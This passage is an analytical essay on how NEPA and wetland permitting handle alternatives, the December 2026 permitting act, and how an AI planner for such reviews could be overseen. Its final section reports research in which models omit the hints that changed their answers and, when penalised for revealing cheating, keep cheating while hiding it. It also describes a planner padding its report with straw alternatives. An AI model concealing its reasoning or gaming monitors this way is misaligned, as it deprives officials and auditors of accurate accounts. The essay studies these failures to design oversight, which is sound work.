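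One of the three criteria was a deadline of 2016, when the utility expected to run short. The deadline helped exclude options as too slow. EPA objected that an applicant's preferred timetable should not eliminate alternatives. The utility finished its own project a decade after the deadline.

The legal dispute was over two phrases in EPA's rules. The rules use a project's "basic" purpose to decide whether it needs to be near water, and its "overall" purposes to decide which alternatives are practicable. EPA said the phrases meant the same thing, but the Corps treated them as different, which let it use a short statement of purpose for the first question and a much more detailed one for the second. For the town, the basic purpose might be to cross the river, and the overall purpose to cross it on four lanes without closing the old bridge.

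Judge Arguello accepted EPA's reading because EPA had written the rules, but the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Tenth Circuit let the Corps keep its combined purpose. There is a decent argument for combining them, since the utility had both problems and one dam might do less harm than two separate projects. But the comparison of alternatives was supposed to determine whether one dam would do less harm.

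Arguello had also applied the test to the applicant's own plan. If a warming climate left no extra water to store, she reasoned, a bigger reservoir would not be practicable either. The appeals court thought the Corps had considered this adequately. Even so, an agency that rejects alternatives because it doubts they would work should, as she did, apply the same doubts to the proposal.

### What the December 2026 act changes

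The permitting act leaves the future of the wetland test somewhat uncertain. The Senate's substitute has a section headed "Permits for dredged or fill material", the kind of permit that covers filling a marsh, but the heading does not show whether the section affects the comparison of alternatives. The detailed test is in EPA's rules, so EPA could also try to weaken it later without another vote in Congress.

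The change to a neighbouring provision is clearer. States and tribes can refuse to certify a federally approved project that would pollute their waters, or set conditions on it. *BAAJA is Sacrificing Clean Water for a Gamble* (2026), by Clean Water Action, which opposed the bill, reports that they would need "clear and convincing evidence" to do either, and that any condition would have to be the "least burdensome" for the developer. This nearly reverses the wetland test, which requires the town to show that no practicable option would do less harm to the marsh, because the state would have to show that no less burdensome condition on the town would protect the water.

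The act could nonetheless make the binding laws more important to a project's opponents. Bookbinder reads the October draft as barring courts from halting a project early over a NEPA violation, but allowing them to do so under other statutes if the challenger shows a "substantial likelihood" of winning. If that provision survived, residents who want to save the marsh would do better to contest the wetland permit than the impact statement. They would need to start by disputing the claim that the crossing cannot close, since that claim would determine which alternatives the Corps considers practicable.

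## Whether the analysis is worth the time it takes

Drivers keep queuing at the old bridge while the town studies another option. Suppose each year of waiting loses 4 points on the official's scale, and a full study of the repair-and-buses option takes two years, losing 8 points in total. If the study leads the official to switch from the marsh bridge (50) to the buses (80), the gain is 30 points, so the study is worth doing if the chance of that switch is above 8/30, or about 27%. If the only alternative the study could find were the old-site bridge (60), the gain would be 10 points, and the chance would have to be above 80%.

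Reformers think real reviews often fail this kind of test, and Congress has shortened or weakened them twice since 2023.

### What reviews and lawsuits cost

The Council on Environmental Quality found in 2020 that final environmental impact statements from 2013 to 2018 averaged 661 pages, with a median of 447. Statements finished between 2010 and 2018 took 4.5 years on average, with a median of 3.5.

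Lawsuits can add further delay, and Joule Post's *BAAJA Permitting Reform Becomes Law and Cuts NEPA Lawsuits to 150 Days* (2026) reports two estimates of how much. Resources for the Future, a research institute, found that opponents sued over nearly a third of the solar projects and half of the wind projects that completed a full EIS. The challenged projects took 53 months to start operating, compared with 38 for the others. The Breakthrough Institute, which favours faster permitting, reviewed 387 NEPA cases that appeals courts decided between 2013 and 2022. Agencies won 71% of the energy cases, but litigation delayed those projects by an average of 3.9 years.

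The 3.9-year estimate covers only disputes that lasted long enough to reach an appeals court, so the 15-month estimate is probably a better guide to an ordinary lawsuit. Even 15 months may be too high, because opponents tend to sue over contentious projects, which might have been slow even without a lawsuit.

Joule Post applies the 15 months to an $845 million solar plant and describes the capital as committed and earning nothing. At 8% interest, that would cost about $85 million. But a developer facing a lawsuit often has not started building. If it has spent only 5% of the money, the interest comes to about $4 million.

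The bigger loss may be the projects that nobody proposes. The Institute for Progress argues that developers cannot predict whether they will be sued or how long a lawsuit will last, which makes borrowing more expensive and discourages marginal projects. These missing projects are as hard to count as the bad ones that Taylor's analysts talk their managers out of.

### Where the rest of the time goes

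Defenders of NEPA reply that the 4.5-year figure applies only to the roughly 1% of federal actions that get an EIS. Reformers can answer that those few include large projects such as railways and transmission lines. Counting actions is a fair way to judge NEPA's burden on the government as a whole, but a poor way to judge whether it slows large projects.

Delay also has other causes. John Ruple, who co-wrote the study of oil and gas fields, later examined about 41,000 Forest Service decisions with Jamie Pleune and Erik Heiny. They found that lighter reviews often did not lead to faster decisions, and they blamed many delays on thin budgets, staff turnover, slow applicants and the requirements of other laws. An office whose only hydrologist can handle six reviews a year will fall behind if it receives nine, and shortening the documents will help only if it saves her time.

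Energy projects also have to wait for a connection to the grid. The median project built between 2018 and 2024 took about 4.5 years from requesting a connection to starting operation, according to figures in Joule Post. If a three-year review and a four-year wait for a connection start on the same day, cutting the review to two years saves no time. A lawsuit that starts after both have finished can delay the project for as long as the lawsuit lasts, which is a good reason for reformers to care more about lawsuits than about the length of review documents.

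### Page limits and deadlines

Since 2023 the statute has limited an EIS to 150 pages, or 300 if the project is extraordinarily complex, and an EA to 75. Agencies have two years to finish an EIS and one to finish an EA. The Council's 1978 rules already said an EIS should normally stay under 150 pages, or 300 for an unusually complex proposal, but agencies routinely went over.

Suppose the town's EIS needs 50 pages for the purpose, the setting and the list of people consulted, and 30 pages for each option. Five options would take 200 pages. To cut the EIS to 150 pages, the town could give each option 20 pages, or it could study only three options and use 140. The official would usually learn more from five short accounts than from three long ones, but the town may prefer to study three.

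Citations and appendices don't count towards the page limit, so the town could also meet it by moving material into appendices. In its August 2026 fact sheet, the Clean Air Task Force found a modest fall in page length. Moving text this way could make a fall look larger than it is, and a page count doesn't show which topics were cut.

The deadline matters most for options that outsiders suggest. Say the agency publishes its draft in month 14 and comments close in month 16. A resident's engineer shows that buses could work, but a proper study would take ten months and only eight remain. The agency can extend the deadline after consulting the town, which is the applicant. The town can't veto an extension, but it can go to court if the agency is late, and an official who wants to avoid that lawsuit may decide that the suggestion came too late.

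The clock also starts at a formal step, such as the notice of intent. Before then, the town and the agency can take as long as they like to settle the list of options, and the public will not see which ones they drop. But a long review gives the town more time to buy land and finish drawings for its preferred option, which makes every other option look worse. A deadline could help if it produced the comparison early enough for the official to act on it.

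### From one set of rules to many

In November 2024 the D.C. Circuit decided *Marin Audubon Society v. Federal Aviation Administration*, a case about sightseeing flights over national parks near San Francisco. Two agencies had approved a plan for the flights under a categorical exclusion, using flights that already had temporary permission as the baseline. The Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program (2024) explains that all three judges found this unlawful. Two of them also concluded, though neither side had raised the question, that the Council on Environmental Quality had no power to issue rules that bind other agencies. Chief Judge Sri Srinivasan dissented from that part.

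The two judges reasoned that Congress created the Council to advise the President. The Council claimed the power to bind agencies under an order that President Carter signed in 1977, but a President cannot give it lawmaking power that Congress has not granted. The full court declined to rehear the case, and most of its judges noted that this part of the opinion was unnecessary to the result. By then President Trump had revoked Carter's order, and the Council withdrew its rules that April.

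Some of the requirements that were lost with the 1978 rules had added very few pages to a review. One was that the record of decision name the option the agency considered environmentally preferable. An official who approved the marsh bridge therefore had to tell the public, in a sentence, which option would have been better for the environment. The statute has no such requirement.

The new agency procedures can also limit public comment. The 2023 amendments require a notice of intent to ask for comments on alternatives, but the 2025 procedures of several agencies, including the Department of the Interior, no longer require a draft EIS for comment. Skipping the draft can save months, but residents may then be able to comment only at the start, before they see which options the agency kept. It also removes the stage after which Ruple and Capone found most of the reductions in harm.

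Separate procedures have some merit, since a forest-thinning project and a gas pipeline raise different questions and the Council's rules had to cover both. But when a project needs two agencies, as the marsh bridge does, a resident has to work out whose rules protect her option. The rules may soon change again, since Joule Post reports that the new permitting act gives agencies until 1 June 2027 to rewrite their procedures. The act's original version would also have written public comment into the statute, according to the Institute for Progress's overview *How the Permitting Deal Works* (2026).

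### The act of December 2026

The Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act passed the Senate by 62 to 33 on 19 November. The House passed the Senate's text unchanged on 1 December, by 249 to 176, and President Trump signed it two days later. CBS News' *House passes permitting reform bill that divided Democrats, sending it to Trump* (2026) reports that 46 Democrats voted for it and 11 Republicans against.

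The act seems to leave the duty to study alternatives mostly as it was. The Congressional Research Service found little more than new terminology in that part of the original bill. The *Summary of Changes Contained in Substitute Amendment*, from the Democrats on the Senate energy and environment committees (ENR and EPW), lists no change to the alternatives clause in November. However, the U.S. Senate's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute* (2026) includes a new statement of NEPA's purpose, which describes a procedure for informing the public about environmental effects and does not mention alternatives. An agency's lawyers could cite that statement to argue that a thin list of options is a minor fault.

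The larger changes affect what happens when the agency leaves an option out. For a resident who wants the buses studied, they look like this:

| | Before the act | Under the act |
|---|---|---|
| Time to sue | Up to six years | 150 days |
| Who can sue over the missing buses | Anyone the decision harms, if somebody raised the issue | Only someone who raised it in comments and alleges "direct harm" |
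| Early order to stop work | Possible for a likely NEPA violation | Not for a NEPA violation alone |
| If she wins | The court can cancel the approval | The agency corrects the study while the approval stays in force |

The 150-day limit covers lawsuits filed since the signing. The new rule on comments applies only to projects whose comment period comes after it.

That rule has a larger effect than the deadline. Bookbinder explains that opponents could previously sue over any issue that anyone had raised, because the agency had already had a chance to respond to it. Under the new rule, a conservation group that commented only on the marsh's birds could not sue over a bus passenger's suggestion of better buses, even if the group could afford a lawyer and the passenger could not. Groups will probably respond by copying one another's comments. If ten groups each raised all 40 known issues, the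 agency would have to sort through 400 objections, even though the law was meant to reduce paperwork.

Bookbinder's memo on the amended bill points out that an agency would not have to consider scientific or technical research that becomes public after it announces the review. This could exclude evidence for a missing option. The residents' engineer could not have checked the town's $40 million detour estimate before the town published it. If her report counts as technical research, the agency could set it aside even though she sent it in before comments closed. Supporters can say that a review has to stop taking in new material at some point.

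The original bill also set strict deadlines that an applicant could enforce in court, with unusual penalties for missing them. Bookbinder reports that if a review ran late, senior career staff involved in it would have to spend at least half their working week fixing the delay, and the head of the agency could not travel more than 25 miles from the office on official business. The amended version kept the travel ban and, according to the Senate ENR and EPW Democrats, extended it to the head of the Army Corps. Officials would therefore face personal penalties for missing a deadline but nothing similar for overlooking an alternative.

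### After the corrected study

A court can still tell the agency to study the buses, but it is less clear what the official could do if she then preferred them. A separate part of the act limits agencies' power to revoke or change permits they have already granted. Bookbinder thought the original version would presumably stop an agency from substantively changing a permit because of a corrected study.

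Supporters disagree about how far this goes. C2ES Action (2026), a climate advocacy group that backed the act, published an analysis in which lawyers at Arnold & Porter point out that the limits do not apply to action "taken pursuant to any applicable law or regulation". This exception probably protects an agency enforcing a pollution law. It may not help much when a review omitted an alternative, because NEPA never requires an official to choose the better option. The official would need another law that let her reopen the approval.

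The lawyers expect NEPA to remain useful for a different reason. Agencies will want a good analysis to defend their decisions, because challengers can still sue under the laws that govern each permit, and the act mostly leaves those remedies unchanged. But the lawyers' summary allows for exceptions, and wetland permits may be one. Bookbinder reads the amended bill as letting a court order the Corps to fix such a permit only if the defect presented an "imminent and substantial danger to human health or the environment". If he is right, the residents would gain much less from contesting the wetland permit than the rest of the act suggests.

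### The bargain

Many supporters saw weaker NEPA lawsuits as part of a trade, because the act also makes it easier to build long transmission lines. C2ES Action says that modelling it helped commission shows cheaper electricity and lower carbon emissions from power plants. Bookbinder replies that in the middle case of the analysis the sponsors relied on, power-sector emissions fall by only about 3% in 2040. NRDC (2026), an environmental group, liked the transmission provisions but opposed the bill because of its other provisions.

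The House Democratic leadership exaggerated in saying that the bill "eliminates judicial review", because courts can still find a review unlawful and send it back. Sankar (2026), in *The permitting bill will let the Trump administration ignore NEPA*, argues more carefully that NEPA becomes almost impossible to enforce without meaningful remedies, especially against agencies acting in bad faith. When the House passed an earlier bill that barred courts from cancelling approvals, the Institute for Progress, which supports reform, acknowledged that this would give developers the most certainty but weaken agencies' incentive to comply.

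Bookbinder predicts that agencies will make minimal effort, and says that probably no one would even sue them over a two-page EIS. He is right that agencies have an incentive to do less, but his prediction seems too pessimistic for most projects. Other agencies still comment, permits still require evidence, and an official may not want to sign a two-page EIS.

Bookbinder also concedes, in a footnote to his first memo, that the change matters less than it seems, because courts know that an agency will probably reach the same result after a corrected study, and had already become reluctant to cancel approvals. If so, the old remedy caused a lot of delay and changed few decisions. Taylor's followers would say that its main value came earlier, when fear of losing in court led agencies to study more options, though nobody has measured how many options were added for that reason.

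### Which pages go first

Suppose the town's draft is 60 pages too long. The town could cut 60 pages about the marsh's frogs and soils, or two options that take up 30 pages each. Cutting the options also removes the risk that the official will prefer one of them, so the town has a reason to cut those instead.

Reformers are right to expect less padding in environmental reviews now that a town loses less when a court rules against it. But for the same reason, the town also risks less by leaving a bus alternative out of the analysis.

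A review can be short without dropping options. The town could spend two months and one page on each idea it rejects, giving a rough cost, the likely time savings and the reason for rejecting it. On the scale used earlier, two months of delay loses about 0.7 points, so the page on the buses would be worth writing if it had even a 3% chance of leading to the 30-point gain. The official might not choose the buses based on one page, but she would know enough to ask for more. Congress could encourage this by applying the page limit only to the description of effects and not to the comparison of options.

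Researchers could compare environmental impact statements for similar projects from before and after 2023 to see whether the page limits are cutting padding or useful analysis. If statements are a third shorter but still compare the same range of options, the limits are cutting padding. It would be a bad sign if options that commenters requested were disappearing faster than those the applicant proposed.

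## What it would achieve to make an AI planner show the options it rejected

A language model could write the town's one-page account of the buses in a few minutes. But if the town also lets the model choose and draft the plan, the model does part of the proposer's job, and the official again sees only the options she is given.

### How agencies use AI in reviews now

The Department of Energy's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) is building AI tools for environmental reviews. PNNL's *PermitAI* slides describe tools that search more than 140,000 past documents, sort public comments and draft sections of new statements. Agencies including the Army Corps of Engineers, the Department of the Interior and EPA are testing the tools or preparing to. PNNL claims that AI cuts the time spent sorting comments by 94% on average, but drafting time by at most about 15%.

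In *DraftNEPABench*, Acharya, Lakha and colleagues gave AI agents the reference documents behind published environmental impact statements and asked them to write 102 sections. Experts graded 25 of the tasks and gave the best agent an average of 4.1 out of 5, though they saw only the best of its five drafts for each task. Newer models would probably do better. Only one of the 102 sections covered alternatives, and three covered purpose and need. *DraftNEPABench* includes few of these sections because the agency and the applicant supply so much of the content. That is sensible for a test of drafting, but a proposer has the most control over an official's choice in these sections. The benchmark is therefore weak evidence of whether an AI planner would offer the official good options.

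Some agencies also use AI to read comments on new regulations. SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026), which summarises a Bloomberg report, describes a tool at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention that classifies each commenter as supporting, opposing or neutral about a proposal. If the town's official used a tool like that, a resident who wrote "try more buses first" might be counted as an opponent, and the official would never see the suggestion. PNNL's comment tool is much better for finding such suggestions because it extracts individual concerns.

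The usual safeguard is a person who checks the result. According to Beveridge & Diamond's *Using AI in NEPA Analysis and Permitting*, an Interior Department order requires a "human-in-the-loop". The highway official already filled that role, but the town still got its marsh bridge by controlling the list of options she saw.

### A planner with two straws

Suppose the town gives an AI planner its maps and traffic counts and asks for a plan. In the same message, the mayor mentions that he has always liked the marsh route. The planner recommends the marsh bridge. A rule requires it to show two options it rejected, so it adds a tunnel and a six-lane bridge:

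| Option | Official's score | In the planner's report? |
|---|---|---|
| Repair the old bridge, add buses, retime the signals | 80 | No |
| Three-lane bridge on the old site | 70 | No |
| Four-lane bridge on the old site | 60 | No |
| Four-lane bridge through the marsh | 50 | Yes, recommended |
| Leave everything as it is | 30 | No, but the official knows about it |
| Tunnel | 20 | Yes, rejected |
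| Six-lane bridge through the marsh | 10 | Yes, rejected |

The official approves the marsh bridge, just as she would have without the rule. This can happen even if the planner isn't deceptive. The mayor's remark may have influenced its recommendation, and it may then have produced two alternatives because the rule required two.

An agency could impose any of these four duties, or several at once:

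- **Explanation:** after choosing, the planner describes the options it rejected.
- **Record:** software records the planner's work as it happens, and the official gets the record.
- **Second proposer:** another system proposes options without seeing the plan.
- **Fixed purpose:** the official sets the purpose and the baseline before planning starts.

### Explaining the rejected options afterwards

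An explanation gives the official the names of some alternatives and a reason against each. An auditor can later check whether the reasons are true, for example whether the tunnel would cost $400 million, but not whether they affected the planner's choice.

Judges already disregard reasons that an agency's lawyers think of after the decision. Experimental evidence supports treating a language model's explanations with similar caution.

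Turpin and colleagues (2023) planted a bias in the questions they gave to early models, for example by suggesting an answer. The models' answers shifted towards the suggestion, but their step-by-step explanations gave other reasons without mentioning it. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic ran a similar test on newer reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. They asked multiple-choice questions with and without a hint. If the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether its working mentioned the hint.

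*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint was also longer on average, so the official shouldn't take a long explanation as a sign of honesty.

Young then ran the test on 12 models whose developers publish the model files, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The acknowledgement rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, depending on the model. It was 53.9% for hints in which the user suggests an answer, the kind closest to the mayor's remark. If a planner behaved the same way and the remark had changed 100 plans, the planner would leave the remark out of its working for about 46 of them.

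Young also describes a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. This is discouraging for the bridge case, because a mayor's preference looks like helpful information.

These experiments are good evidence that a model's stated reasons can leave out what changed its answer. We can only infer that the same would happen with plans. Answering a question with four possible answers is much simpler than planning a bridge, and a planner might have to write down more of its reasoning to do the work at all. But the experimenters knew which hint to look for, while an official reading a plan usually doesn't know what to look for.

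The other weakness of this duty is that it can be met with straw alternatives, options that nobody is likely to choose. According to the legal record, agencies filled early impact statements with them even though courts were enforcing the law, and an AI planner can produce them much faster.

### Keeping a record during the choice

The official could learn from a record when each option first appeared, how much work the planner did on it and when the planner dropped it. She could see if the planner had estimated the time savings from buses and then dropped that option after rereading the mayor's message. She could also see that the tunnel appeared only after the planner had made its recommendation.

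The record consists of the model's own working, which may be incomplete, and a log of the instructions, the files the planner opened and the drafts it produced. The log is harder to distort because ordinary software writes it instead of the model.

Still, a planner's working is more informative than its final report. Young searched for words that acknowledged the hint and found them in about 87.5% of the models' working but only 28.6% of their final answers. These percentages don't match the earlier figures because a keyword search is cruder than the method used there. An official who receives only the planner's report is like someone who reads only the final answers.

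The steps a model writes out aren't always how it reached its answer, though. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) tested 16 models to see whether their answers depended on the steps they had written. In most general-purpose models, fewer than 18% of the steps were necessary. In OpenAI's o4-mini, which had extra training in reasoning, 74% to 88% of the steps were necessary on five of six tasks, but only 24% were on medical questions.

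An unnecessary step may still be true. One of the tasks was to judge whether a piece of text was positive or negative, which a model can probably do without writing out any steps. Comparing bridges takes longer calculations, so the written steps may matter more there. But the official can't assume they do, because the figure varied so much between tasks for the same model.

She also needs the planner's original instructions. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) tested whether models would stick to a source document that conflicted with their training. In 65.1% of Claude's cases, the working contained an argument that the source was misinformation, and the output then departed from it. That looks responsible to someone who doesn't know the task was to follow the source. GPT-4o's most common failure was to depart from the source without mentioning it. A reader with the instructions and the working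 can see the first kind of failure but not the second. If the official had asked for the least harmful crossing, she could object to an argument in the working that speed mattered more, but she would have nothing to object to if the working covered only the layout of the report.

A full record may also be too long for anyone to read. The best agent in *DraftNEPABench* processed an average of 2.4 million tokens (pieces of words) per section, while the published sections averaged 1,266 words. The official would need another AI system to search the record for her. *Benchmarking LLMs for Environmental Review and Permitting* (Meyur, Phan and colleagues, 2025) tested five models on questions that included why an agency had not considered an alternative. The models did best when given the right passage, and worse when they had to find the answer in a whole document. Newer models handle long documents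 better, but the official would still depend on a search that she couldn't fully check.

#### Running the planner again

With a record, an auditor can delete the mayor's remark and run the AI planner again, a kind of audit that has no equivalent with human planners.

If the planner recommends the marsh bridge in 70 of 100 runs with the remark and 30 of 100 without it, the remark raised the chance of that recommendation by about 40 percentage points, whatever reasons the planner gave. The runs without the remark provide the comparison group that studies of NEPA have lacked, since the town's consultants can't redo their analysis as if they had never met the mayor.

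The auditor needs the same version of the model and everything that went into it. Raab, Nally and colleagues (2025) show in *Audit, Alignment, and Optimization of LM-Powered Subroutines* that an agency can keep much of this. Their comment-sorting tool records every prompt, input and output, and which outputs depended on which. It uses the model only for narrow tasks, such as extracting a concern from a letter, and leaves the overall decisions to ordinary code. This makes the tool easier to audit, but a planner whose job is to generate options would be hard to restrict in the same way.

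Federal agencies may not have to keep all of this material. According to GovExec's *National Archives says agencies’ AI use does not automatically create federal records* (2026), AI inputs and outputs can count as federal records depending on how the agency used them. An agency that wants to be able to repeat the planner's work should therefore decide what to save before it starts.

The record can also become less accurate if developers use it to train the planner. Researchers at OpenAI (Baker and colleagues, 2025) penalised a model when its working revealed that it was cheating on a task. With enough of this training, the model went on cheating but stopped writing about it. Judge Kleinfeld similarly warned that punishing officials for putting their preferences in writing would produce winks and nods. An agency could reduce the risk by using the record to reject bad plans and not to reward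 working that looks good. But a developer who keeps only the models that pass inspection would still be selecting for it.

A record of rejected options contains only those that a person or the AI planner thought of, so if neither thought of buses, the record will have no entry for them.

### Asking a second system

A second system that hasn't seen the plan can supply an option that never came up. In the bridge example, suppose it proposes one of the top four options in the table, each with the same probability. The official then chooses between that option and the marsh bridge:

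| Second system proposes | Official's result | Gain over the marsh bridge |
|---|---|---|
| Repair and buses | 80 | 30 |
| Three-lane bridge | 70 | 20 |
| Old-site four-lane bridge | 60 | 10 |
| Marsh bridge | 50 | 0 |

The average gain is 15 points. The planner's two straws added nothing, and another 50 like them would also have added nothing.

Since AI options are cheap, the official could ask for more than one. But she still has to check them, so suppose each proposal costs her 2 points' worth of time, even if it repeats an earlier one:

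| Independent proposals | Average gain | Gain minus the cost of checking |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.0 | 13.0 |
| 3 | 24.4 | 18.4 |
| 10 | 29.4 | 9.4 |

Three proposals are better than ten here, because most of the last seven tell her nothing new.

The example assumes that the second system is independent, which is harder to arrange than it sounds. If both systems run on the same model, they may tend to choose the same kind of project. If the second system chooses the marsh bridge again 80% of the time and otherwise picks one of the three better options at random, the average gain falls from 15 points to 4. Using a different developer's model might help, although developers train on much of the same text. Keeping the mayor's remark out of the second system's instructions would certainly help.

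An auditor can measure how often the two systems give the same recommendation. If they agree in 95 of 100 projects, either the first system's plans are good or both systems miss the same problems. Engineers could examine a sample to find out which. The auditor could also count how often officials switched to the independent option.

This duty can also fail as the Carmel River study did, when the Corps' specialist "skimped" on the alternatives a reviewer requested. A planner that had to write up the second system's suggestion could give it one vague page. The second system should therefore get the same data and develop its own option, and somebody other than the planner should write the comparison.

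The gains in these tables are calculated from invented scores. The legal record gives some support to the general idea, since outsiders have sometimes supplied useful options, such as the apple farmer's railway route. But it doesn't show that a second AI system would do the same, because the farmer knew the land and the system may have only the files the town gave it.

AI could also make the lottery experiment cheaper. In that experiment, an agency pays engineers to develop an extra option for some of its environmental assessments, chosen by lottery. An AI system could draft all the extra options, and the engineers could develop only the most promising ones.

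### Fixing the purpose and the baseline first

None of this helps much if the planner's instructions say "provide four lanes across the river". The second system will follow the same instructions, and if it picks at random from the options that still qualify, the average gain shrinks:

| Purpose in the instructions | Options the second system can propose | Average gain |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce rush-hour delay at the crossing | 80, 70, 60 or 50 | 15 |
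| Provide four lanes | 60 or 50 | 5 |
| Provide four lanes without closing the crossing | 50 | 0 |

If the official writes the purpose herself before planning starts, the town can't tailor it to the marsh bridge. She should set the baseline at the same time. If 10,000 vehicles cross the old bridge each day, 1% annual growth would raise that to about 12,200 in 20 years, and 4% growth to about 21,900. A planner that can choose the growth rate after choosing the bridge can make doing nothing look almost as bad as it must to justify the bridge.

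Requiring an AI planner to show the options it rejected mainly lets the official and any later auditor check those rejections. If the planner dropped the buses because they don't provide four lanes, but the purpose was to reduce delay, the mistake is obvious. The requirement doesn't tell the official about any new options.

Having the official write the purpose can fail if she is busy and asks the planner to draft it. She may also write a bad one herself, because people often discover what they care about by looking at the options. Perhaps she didn't realise how much two years of detours would bother her until she saw the option of a bridge on the old site. The planner can also later apply its own, narrower test, as the Bureau of Land Management did at Willow when it kept only designs that would fully develop the oil field.

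A wrong purpose is faster to correct with an AI planner. In an ordinary review, changing the purpose after the draft can mean another year of work. With an AI planner, the official could change the instructions and get new plans the same day, as long as the record showed the old purpose, the new one and who asked for the change.

The argument for this duty is an inference from court decisions on purpose statements. Those decisions show how a narrow purpose removes options, but not that an approver would write a better one. The Corps, for example, was the approver when it accepted Marion's demand for a single reservoir.

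### Proposals for AI that resemble environmental review

Andrew Selbst's *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (2021) examines proposals, modelled partly on NEPA, to make companies study the social harms of an algorithm before they use it. Selbst points out that the company has most of the relevant information, so the law would depend on its cooperation. He expects the profit motive and the fear of lawsuits to make it hard, at least at first, to get companies to reduce harms early. He thinks regulators could still learn from the documents how companies build these systems, even if compliance is patchy.

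For the bridge, that is a reason to keep records even when they don't change this year's decision. An official who read 200 of them might notice that planners keep dropping buses at the same stage, and could then write a better rule. But she would need access to them. PEER's *Groups Appeal EPA’s Refusal to Release Impact Assessments for High-Impact Artificial Intelligence* (2026) concerns the agency's refusal to give outside groups the assessments of its own AI tools. An agency can still learn from assessments it doesn't release, but its critics can't use them.

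A related proposal comes from discrimination law. *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Black, Koepke and colleagues, 2024) starts from the fact that developers can often build many models that are equally accurate but treat groups differently. Suppose two models predict equally well who will repay a loan. Both approve 60% of white applicants, but one approves 40% of Black applicants and the other 52%. A lender that uses the first model is causing a disparity it could have reduced at little cost.

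Under the traditional legal test, the person who brings the case often has to show that a less discriminatory alternative exists. That is hard to do without the lender's data, just as it is hard for a resident to design a bus service without the town's traffic model. Black and colleagues want companies to have a duty to search for such alternatives themselves. Such a duty is closer to the wetland rules than to NEPA, because missing information would count against the proposer.

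A duty to search suits lending because a computer can build hundreds of models and score them all on accuracy and disparity. A program can't score the bridge options the same way, because people disagree about how many minutes of delay an acre of marsh is worth. The duty will therefore work best on the parts of a plan that have agreed measures, such as cost or acres filled, and the official will have to judge the rest.

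### Cheap options and missing critics

An AI planner removes one of the best excuses for considering only a few options, which is that studying more would take too long. The two-year bus study needed about a 27% chance of changing the decision to be worth the delay, while a one-day study would need a chance of only about one in 2,700. The agents in *DraftNEPABench* took between 8 and 14 minutes on average to draft a section of an environmental review.

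A model can describe a bus service in ten minutes, but finding out how many drivers would take the bus requires a survey. If nobody has done one, the planner has to guess or borrow a figure from another town. With AI, planners can quickly find out which options are worth a survey, but the survey still costs about as much as it did before.

The conditions around the choice also differ:

| | Federal review with a full impact statement | AI planner inside a company or agency |
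|---|---|---|
| Describing another option | Often weeks or months | Minutes |
| Collecting new facts about it | Slow | Usually just as slow |
| Outsiders who can suggest options | Other agencies, and usually the public | Often none |
| Who can reject the reasoning | The approver and, in some cases, a court | Usually only the approver |
| Repeating the choice with one thing changed | Impossible | Possible with a good record |

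Taylor's theory of why NEPA worked depends on outsiders and courts, the subjects of two rows in the table. Suppose a hospital asks an AI planner how to move its patient records to a new system, and a manager approves the plan that afternoon. No rival agency will comment on the options, and patients won't hear about them. Requiring the planner to list rejected alternatives would copy NEPA's paperwork without the pressure that, on Taylor's account, made agencies take it seriously. This is an inference, but defenders and critics of NEPA should both find it plausible.

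Georgetown Law's *The Two Speeds of NEPA Review at Burgum's DOI* reports that the Bureau of Land Management has stopped taking public comments on some draft environmental impact statements. *Using AI in NEPA Review* (Saren, 2025) argues that AI-assisted statements without a traceable rationale could be especially vulnerable in court. That prediction was reasonable, but under *Seven County* judges are supposed to defer to agencies, and the 2026 act reduces the consequences of losing. A judge might still decline to defer if the official had copied the AI planner's list of alternatives.

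Where the public can still comment, AI could help critics too. The residents could use a model to draft a rough plan for the buses in an evening, without paying an engineer and in time to avoid issue waiver. Raab and colleagues note that members of the public already use generative AI to write comments. If many people do this, the agency may receive 400 plausible options and use its own AI system to sort them. The official would then again depend on whoever controls the shortlist, unless she reads a random sample of the options the system left out.

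An organisation with no outside critics has to pay people to challenge its plans. It could give the second system to a team that doesn't report to the planner's owner, and let that team send options straight to the approver. It could also check a sample of finished decisions. Suppose it approves 1,000 AI plans a year, picks 50 at random and pays an engineer $20,000 per plan to develop one more option. If the approver prefers the engineer's option in ten of the 50 cases, the planner is probably missing a better option in between 100 and 300 of the 1,000 plans. The check would cost $1 million and directly measure how often better options are missed, which studies of NEPA have had to guess from finished documents.

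The approver has to check the options before the planner acts. An AI agent that can sign contracts or move files might carry out half the plan while the approver is still reading, making the other options steadily worse, as happened when the town bought land for its bridge. The organisation can prevent this by withholding the planner's power to spend money or change anything until the approver has decided. This is easier to do with software than with a town, which can start buying land at any time.
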